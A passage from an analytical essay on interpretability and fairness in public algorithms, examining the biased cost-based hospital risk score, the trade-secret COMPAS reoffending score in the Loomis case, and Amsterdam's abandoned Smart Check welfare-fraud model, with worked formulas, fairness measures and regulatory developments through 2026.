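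The designers had assumed that a patient who was very likely to survive in hospital would be very likely to survive at home. Nobody could test that by inspecting the network, because the assumption concerns what happens to patients outside hospital. The cost algorithm was based on the assumption that people who will cost more need more care. This is true on average, since sick people generally get more treatment, but it is less reliable for people who have trouble getting treatment.

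In the pneumonia case, however, the readable model exposed the fault, because any doctor who reads that asthma makes pneumonia safer knows that something is wrong. The corresponding rule in the hospital algorithm, that patients with higher past spending get higher scores, looks sensible. Interpretability seems best at exposing a bad link when the model's rule contradicts something the reader already knows. When the rule agrees with a common assumption, a clear explanation may make people more confident in the rule.

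Sullivan also thinks that existing methods can usually tell people enough about how a model reaches its decisions. This is optimistic, since post-hoc explanations are only approximations, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because link uncertainty would remain even with a perfect explanation. She adds that the evidence needed depends on the stakes. A reader can accept a recommended news article with very little evidence, but a patient choosing a doctor through a recommendation system needs to know more about how the system works.

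### Was the fault in the model after all?

Analysts used data to find the fault and mostly fix it. This does not show that it was an ordinary technical fault, because what caused it, what revealed it and what fixed it were three different things.

The trained model predicted cost well, as its developers intended. In the notation used earlier, they searched for a rule *h* with a small loss *L*(*h*), where *L* measured errors in predicting cost. The mistake was in the choice of *L*. One can call that choice part of the model, since engineers write it down in code, or part of the setting, since people made it for reasons that had little to do with code. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and insurance claims record costs neatly, while illness has no single measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted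 cost. Corporate greed does not fully explain the choice, since non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar algorithms, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable on its face.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with medical records, separately for Black and white patients, not through an explanation of the model. They needed to know the model's target to work out the cause, so disclosure mattered. But people in the industry already knew the target, and for years nobody seems to have acted on what it implied. The doctors who reviewed the scores also made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

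The fix was technical, which is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The algorithm could be made much less biased without first ending racial inequality in American medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. They also point out that choosing a better label requires a deep understanding of the field. In this case, the fix also required a manufacturer willing to check the findings and researchers willing to help it without pay. Another firm could have refused, and the law did not clearly require this one to agree.

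The repair was also limited. The new target reduced the harm that unequal access did through the algorithm, but Black patients still received less care for the same illnesses. The study measured the 84% in data and reports a plan to build the improvement into a future version of the product. It doesn't report that anyone's health improved. The same kind of fault can arise wherever the recorded outcome results from unequal treatment. For instance, police records of crime partly reflect where officers patrol, and records of welfare fraud partly reflect whom officials chose to investigate.

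### The rules since the study

Algorithms still influence much of American health spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) discusses the algorithm that sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans, which account for more than $450 billion a year, and presents two alternatives that could direct money more fairly to minority patients.

Regulators first responded to concerns about medical algorithms by requiring disclosure. In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made transparency about predictive algorithms a condition of certifying health software. HHS (2023) said that this would let clinicians assess the algorithms for fairness and validity, among other things, and that certified software supported care in more than 96% of hospitals. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule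 has required developers since January 2025 to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, what its known risks are and how well it performed.

The government has now decided to drop this requirement. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), comes from ONC, which oversees health software for the department. It was published on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect 60 days later. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified the original proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the changes as a whole are meant to save $1.5 billion.

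The office has some reason to doubt the list's usefulness, since 31 facts may well not have exposed the problem with the cost algorithm. A hospital might have read that the tool predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients and been reassured. But the list would have given a suspicious hospital somewhere to start, and hospitals that lose it will have to rely more on what vendors choose to tell them.

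Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and in 2024 the department extended the section's rules to cover tools that support decisions about patients' care. According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools. The College adds that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less certain. A court later struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). In a June 2026 press release, HHS promised continued enforcement against racial discrimination.

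KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer use disparate impact, a practice's unequal effect on different groups regardless of intent, to establish discrimination under that law. The hospital algorithm was a clear example, since its developers left out race and apparently meant no harm. The rule on decision tools is based on section 1557 and not directly on Title VI, so patients' protection against a similar algorithm will probably depend on how the department and the courts read the two laws together.

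## A reoffending score kept secret by its vendor

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the hospital algorithm's bias because they had its inputs, its scores and its target. Defendants in American courts usually get less information about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. They can see their score and the answers used to calculate it, but the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. The formula is probably quite simple, so the obstacle is mainly legal and commercial, rather than the difficulty of understanding a complex model.

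### What Loomis asked to see

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Staff fill in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. The software then produces three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently. A separate part identifies needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

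The scores describe groups, much as an insurer's tables do. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how a judge used the score at a sentencing hearing. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing gave him high scores on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS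 had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new hearing. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging the score's scientific validity. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighted each factor and how it turned the factors into a score, but Northpointe disclosed neither. The two sides could not even agree on how the software used his sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

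The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes. It added that the sentencing judge had seen the same document. The law professor Brandon Garrett later pointed out that the judge therefore understood the calculation no better than the defence did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

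The court required warnings to judges instead of disclosure. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must state that the vendor has kept the weights secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that no study has checked the tool on Wisconsin's population and that the developer intended it for corrections staff. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

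The limits on use may well protect some defendants. The warning about secrecy does less, because judges who read it still don't know what is in the score. For example, COMPAS's risk scores leave out the current charge. In Florida, a man with no record who was facing a kidnapping charge received the lowest possible score. A judge who didn't know about the omission could easily assume that the score took the kidnapping charge into account.

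### A short formula and three rules

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as

score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × education and work + *w*₅ × history of non-compliance.

The company keeps secret the weights *w* and the way it combines 26 questionnaire items into the last three terms. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests anyone could understand the model if the company published it. The vendor, equivant, has also stressed the model's simplicity. In its 2018 statement *Official Response to Science Advances*, it disputed researchers' claim that the risk score used 137 inputs. It said the score used six, and that the vast majority of the 137 concerned needs.

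Simple public models predict about as well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a method called CORELS, which produces short lists of if-then rules. Rudin was one of the researchers. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
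2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them could win, so it ends with a proof that no list built from the same ingredients does better on the training data. Without such a proof, an analyst who fails to find an accurate readable model can't tell whether none exists or whether she searched badly.

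On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found their rule lists about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that the two have similar rates of false alarms and of missed reoffenders. The Wisconsin justices already had some evidence that a simple model could match COMPAS, because Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well.

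equivant took a similar finding by other researchers as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well, and questioned whether they had tested their simple model on a separate sample. The first point is fair as far as it goes. But a court choosing between two equally accurate tools has little reason to prefer the one that nobody in the courtroom can check. Neither tool is impressive, either. Abrahamson's opinion cites a New York study that found COMPAS 71% accurate, which leaves it wrong more than a quarter of the time.

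### What the secrecy hid

Outsiders can test a secret score's overall accuracy by comparing scores with later records. The New York study did this for COMPAS and found its accuracy satisfactory. California found in 2010 that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Secrecy makes it harder to find out why the scores come out as they do, or whether one person's score is right.

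In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores in Broward County and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. (It also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, which raises a separate question about how to measure fairness.) The model was in effect a post-hoc explanation of a formula the reporters could not see. It assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, as the formula in Northpointe's guide implies.

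Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost nothing on their record. These points formed a bent line, not the straight one they would form if the guide were right. Each extra year lowered the general score by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. They then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. In their best model, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

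This reconstruction is also guesswork, though more careful. Rudin and colleagues lacked defendants' answers to the questions on work, education or drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their result. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, "It is an equation!" Their argument is the stronger one. The model whose contents journalists and academics were arguing about would probably fit on a page or two.

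The secrecy harmed Glenn Rodríguez more. A parole board denied him release after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, and he noticed the mistake only afterwards. He could show that the answer was wrong but not that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. His case is the best argument against the Wisconsin court's view that it is enough for a defendant to be able to check the answers.

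Such mistakes may be common. If staff got 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries would contain at least one error 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The violence score uses only 26 items, so the figure for it would be 23%. For a rule list that needs age, sex and prior offences, it would be 3%. Rudin and colleagues describe a mistake with a simple, open scoring system too. Someone mistyped a California defendant's record, a court released him before trial, and he then murdered a bystander. An open formula doesn't prevent typing errors, but it lets others find them and work out what difference they made.

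### Rudin's remedy and who could enforce it

Rudin wants developers to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead, because post-hoc explanations are only approximations. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones. It may also reproduce the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a separate model could predict COMPAS scores quite well by using race, even if COMPAS ignored it. She thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake.

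The argument for readable models is a stronger answer to the critics of interpretability than a promise of better explanations. A readable model would have let Rodríguez recalculate his score and shown judges that it left out the current charge. The argument works best when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences, as they are in courts.

Researchers cannot make a court use the better model. Rudin admits that the evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary tools, and she gives a plausible reason. A company can charge for COMPAS, but it has no obvious way to make money from three rules that a judge could memorise. The company also loses nothing when a mistake keeps someone in prison. She thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle, and suggests two possible policies. The stricter would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions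 when a readable model performs equally well. The milder would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Either would need someone to choose the test data, define "equally well" and punish those who ignore the result.

Government buyers are probably best placed to require openness. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and could have made a public formula a condition of the contract. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 8* holds that governments must not deploy risk assessments that rely on trade secrets, because these tools embody public policy and should be as open as any law. Wisconsin could also have bought or built a different tool. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020), a law review article, reports that some states have created their own tools for parole decisions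 and others use transparent arithmetic scores. Judges could also have enforced openness by refusing to consider a score that the defence cannot examine. Wisconsin's highest court could have done this but required warnings instead.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies defend secrecy by arguing that they won't pay for research that competitors can copy. An equivant executive quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* described the algorithms as the key to the product. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of painstaking work and that protecting such work is normally reasonable. But they reply that academics have produced equally accurate models at no cost to the courts, so the public gets nothing in return for the secrecy. Their reply seems right for predicting risk, but less clearly so for COMPAS's assessment of needs, which a three-rule list does not replace.

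Companies can also protect an invention without hiding it. Moore (2017) points out in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* that a patent requires the inventor to describe the invention in detail and that copyright allows fair use, while trade secret law has few such limits. According to Rudin and colleagues, by 2020 Northpointe itself was trying to make its model public under a patent, which makes it hard to believe that its business depended on secrecy.

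The other defence is that people would game a published score. Cofone and Strandburg's test, described earlier, is whether people can easily change what the system measures without deserving a better result. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, a June 2026 essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert, gives a similar test with three conditions. Gaming is a serious risk when people have strong incentives to beat the system, when they can work out how inputs affect the result, and when the system measures something other than what it is meant to achieve. Talbert's example is credit scoring, where an industry now helps people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy.

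Defendants have an incentive to game the score, but they can't change their age, and they can keep a criminal record short only by avoiding arrest, which is mostly what the courts want. Secrecy is easier to defend for interview questions, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, because a defendant can lie. Even there, secret weights add little protection. The Appeal, a news site on criminal justice, notes that the questionnaires are freely available even for tools from the most secretive vendors, and most people can guess which answer sounds better. If a few questions are easy to fake, a state could drop them, since the rule list doesn't use them and predicts just as well.

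### Who gets to see the formula

Talbert's essay distinguishes disclosure to regulators from disclosure to the people a system scores. He favours disclosure to regulators where people are likely to game the system, along with independent auditors, mandatory reports on unequal results, and secure facilities where approved researchers could examine a model without publishing it. An auditor with this access could have quickly settled the argument over age and race.

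Disclosure to officials would have done much less for Rodríguez, who needed to recalculate one score. Talbert acknowledges that individuals find it harder to challenge decisions without the details. That drawback seems too serious in criminal cases, because a defendant has a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. Disclosure to officials also works only if they use the information. Northpointe has said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. If Wisconsin's agency had such access in 2016, that access did not help the justices, who got few answers from the state's lawyer.

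Lawmakers in 2026 still differ on which of the two kinds of disclosure to emphasize. According to The Regulatory Review, the European Union's AI Act makes systems transparent to regulators, while new American state laws have put more weight on disclosure to the people affected and their right to seek explanations. The vendor of COMPAS has kept defending it. A teaching case from the City University of New York lists a 2024 company paper called "Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument".

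### What a court should do with a readable score

If Wisconsin had used the three rules instead of COMPAS, the third rule would almost certainly have predicted another arrest for Loomis, because his file recorded 12. He could have checked that prediction in seconds, but he would probably have received the same sentence.

Even a clear prediction of arrest does not determine what a judge should do about it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. It calls a risk score "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, partly because future risk has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for a past crime. The score also doesn't show whether prison would make the person less dangerous. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists "cannot be used for policy-making", since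 the lists don't model causes or account for some errors being worse than others.

The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it also makes an offender less to blame, and a court has to decide which matters more. COMPAS's weights for age raise the same conflict, but they are secret, whereas a defence lawyer can at least read the rule and object to it.

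Liu and Li (2023) argue in *Is Machine Learning Unsafe and Irresponsible in Social Sciences?* that researchers expect far too much of interpretability. They criticise a readable model from Rudin's own group that gave more weight to the number of times a person had been sent to alcohol and drug classes than to prior drug charges. They think this makes no theoretical sense, since the charges are more serious. The example is weaker than they suggest, because a less serious fact can still be a better predictor. They could also only raise the objection because the model was readable. Their stronger argument is that even a completely interpretable model can't correct the inequalities in the world that produced its data.

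Rudin and colleagues oppose basing any decision on age and criminal history alone, and want judges to also consider information missing from the database, such as a new drug treatment programme. They would keep risk scores because a judge deciding without one is also a black box, and possibly a more biased one. Some places have used risk assessments to reduce imprisonment, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020). A score's effect on imprisonment depends largely on whether judges use it to release low-risk people or to hold high-risk people for longer, and the same three rules could be used for either purpose.

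## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It tried to avoid the kind of secrecy found in Wisconsin, where judges relied on a score that nobody in the courtroom could check. The city picked a readable type of model, disclosed its inputs, tested it for bias and consulted welfare recipients. In 2023 it tried the model on real applicants, found it neither fair nor effective, and abandoned it.

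Officials had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, begins in 1984, when Albine Grumböck, a single mother on welfare, learned that a neighbour who worked at the local welfare office had been spying on her. He had recorded visits from a male friend, who could in theory have been giving her money she hadn't declared. The office cut her benefits, but she challenged the decision in court and won.

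Algorithms later put many more people under this sort of suspicion. The national government used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A year earlier, a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court decided the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against the right to privacy.

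### How Smart Check scored an application

A caseworker in Amsterdam checks each new welfare application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find mistakes in a larger share of their applications. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

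Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of inherently interpretable model that has a separate curve for each input. To score an applicant, the program reads the height of each curve at that applicant's value and adds the heights to a fixed starting number *b*. With 15 inputs, the total is

*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅),

where *x*₁ might be the applicant's assets and *f*₁ the curve for assets. A second formula turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1:

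risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Training starts with flat curves. The computer adjusts each curve slightly in turn to reduce the errors on past cases, and repeats the round many times. Researchers call these small, repeated corrections "boosting". The curves can bend to fit the data, which makes the model more flexible than a points table, and some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. But anyone can plot a curve and read off how much a given value adds to the total.

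For example, suppose an applicant has the following record. The first three inputs are real ones, but the numbers are invented.

| Part of the score | Contribution to *s* |
|---|---|
| Starting number | −0.20 |
| Received benefits before | +0.35 |
| Assets of €3,000 | −0.15 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.40 |
| The other twelve inputs | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.30 |

A total of 0.30 gives a risk score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56, so this one would go to the investigators. If the applicant had only two addresses on file, and that added 0.20 instead of 0.40, the score would be 0.52 and the application would not be flagged.

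The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points out two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that its staff were partly subjective in judging which cases were "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

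A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would first check whether the application needed investigation. A second would investigate, and someone from another department would make the final decision. But during an investigation, officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payments may be late. More than half of investigations into applications find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

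### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports obtained counts of the first model's right and wrong flags for several groups. A flag was wrong if staff decided that the application did not need investigation. In the table, "blameless" applicants are all those whose applications did not need investigation, whether or not the model flagged them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
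| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The third row is calculated from the first two. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 137 people. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, a third of them wrongly, for a total of 177 people wrongly flagged.

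Officials who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which group the model treated worse. An official who wants flags to be equally reliable for everyone would say Dutch applicants, because flags against them were wrong more often, while one who wants to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly would say non-Dutch applicants.

The measures conflict because the two groups differ in how many applications needed investigation. The figures imply that staff thought about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones did. Let *p* be that share, *q* the share of flags that are wrong and *t* the share of faulty applications that the model catches. Then

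share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

If engineers made *t* 50% and *q* 40% for both groups, the model would still flag about 30% of blameless Dutch applicants and 49% of blameless non-Dutch ones, because *p* differs. When *p* differs, no imperfect model can make *t*, *q* and the share of blameless applicants flagged all equal across the groups. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, since a bad model can sometimes improve on several at once.

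The argument over COMPAS had the same source. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report on how governments profile people for risk, summarises ProPublica's figures. COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were about as accurate for white defendants (59%) as for Black defendants (63%). But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk.

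Amsterdam decided to equalise the third measure, the share of each whole group wrongly flagged. Officials argued that the second measure, the share of flags that are wrong, mostly shows how efficient a model is, and that the harm of a needless investigation mattered more. Their choice was reasonable, but it was a value judgement that data could not settle. A taxpayer who cares most about wasted investigations could reasonably choose the second measure.

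The city's measure also fails to account for how many people in each group were blameless. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 applicants in both groups, it would have passed. But about 403 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 530 per 1,000 Dutch ones, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch one.

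Every measure except the first also depends on the staff's verdicts being correct. If staff were quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, some flags counted as right were wrong, and the model was harsher on foreigners than those three rows indicate. The hospital algorithm had a similar problem, because its recorded outcome was a poor measure of what people cared about.

### Reweighting the data

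The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias. The first model would therefore have replaced one bias with another, against people the city especially wanted to protect.

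To correct it, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, the data might contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 45 of them with that label. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, the non-Western group counts as 50 cases with the label and 50 without it. Giving more weight to the 45 labelled Western cases and less to the other 55 can produce the same even split. The model should then be less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs of a faulty application.

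This worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse under the new one. Lighthouse Reports later found this bias, which the city had not checked for.

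Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem, arguing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. More testing can't easily rule this out, because each extra trait multiplies the number of groups to check and leaves fewer people in each.

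### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July.

The model failed on both of the city's aims. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

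The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases it was trained on needed investigation, so it greatly overestimated how many real applications did. If only 7% of real applications need investigation, one that scores 0.56 has roughly a 9% chance of needing it, assuming the model is otherwise sound. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

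The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The same percentage gap would be less likely to be chance if there were more wrong flags in total. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year for testing and improvements. That was sensible on statistical grounds, but it would have meant investigating more people because of flags from a model that might be discriminating against them.

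De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

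The end of the project removed the model as a source of unfairness, but caseworkers took over again, with the biases the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, though the city treated it as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

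### The people it would judge

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check from the start. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, they used fewer inputs and excluded age, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

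The project's staff answered that Smart Check would make enforcement more proportionate, because better screening would spare people needless investigations. Bodaar recalled that until 2007 the department had visited every applicant's home. The staff also wanted to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, so the 3% figure for fraud covers only part of what they were looking for. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because it had "too much emotion" and feared another scandal.

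The staff's case was reasonable until the pilot, because caseworkers were already screening every applicant and wrongly flagging many of them. But it depended on a forecast that the model would flag fewer people, and the forecast was wrong. De Koning's remark about emotion was a poor reply to people who had given a reason and a number. The council wasn't defending the caseworkers either. When journalists told Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, that the existing process was biased, she replied that the council had "always said" it was discriminatory.

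Even a perfect Smart Check could not have met the council's other demands. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted higher benefits to match the cost of living, less paperwork and less distrust. Like the critics of the mulching machine, they objected to the system's purpose. The city could have granted only some of these demands. Its spokesperson said that national law "creates distrust" and obliges cities to punish people. A city policy document describes a plan to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unintended mistakes, which may help applicants more than a better model would.

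The council could only advise, and the city went ahead without its consent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Consultation improved the model, but nobody outside the project could stop it until the results embarrassed the city.

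### What the readable model contributed

The city discovered the bias by counting wrong flags in each group. It could not have found the bias from the curves alone, because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. Suppose that having more addresses raises an applicant's score, and that migrants have moved house more often. Migrants will then score higher on average even though the curve is the same for everyone, and an analyst can find this out only with data on which applicants are migrants.

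Because the model was readable, journalists could invent an applicant and see how each detail affected the score. According to the register entry, the model also showed which data had led to a flag, which could in principle help an applicant correct a mistaken record. Glenn Rodríguez lacked this benefit when someone filled in his COMPAS form wrongly. It is unclear whether anyone in Amsterdam benefited in this way.

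Smart Check's failure therefore doesn't refute Rudin's argument for readable models. A black box trained on the same 3,400 verdicts would probably have failed too, and engineers would have found it harder to work out why. But the failure is evidence against expecting a model to be fair because it is readable. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is stronger evidence. It used rigid automated rules without AI, and Amnesty International reports that it wrongly accused about 400,000 benefit claimants of misreporting their income.

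Openness and testing did more good than readability. The team measured results on real applications, knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and compared the model with caseworkers as well as with an ideal. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. This method requires some trust, since officials could have invented the numbers, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. But it let outsiders find a bias against parents that the city had missed.

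Politics mattered at least as much as the figures. Groot Wassink worked in a country where biased algorithms had already brought down a government, and he expected other parties to attack him. A politician with less to fear could have granted de Koning his extra year on the same figures. But without them, Groot Wassink would have had little reason to stop.

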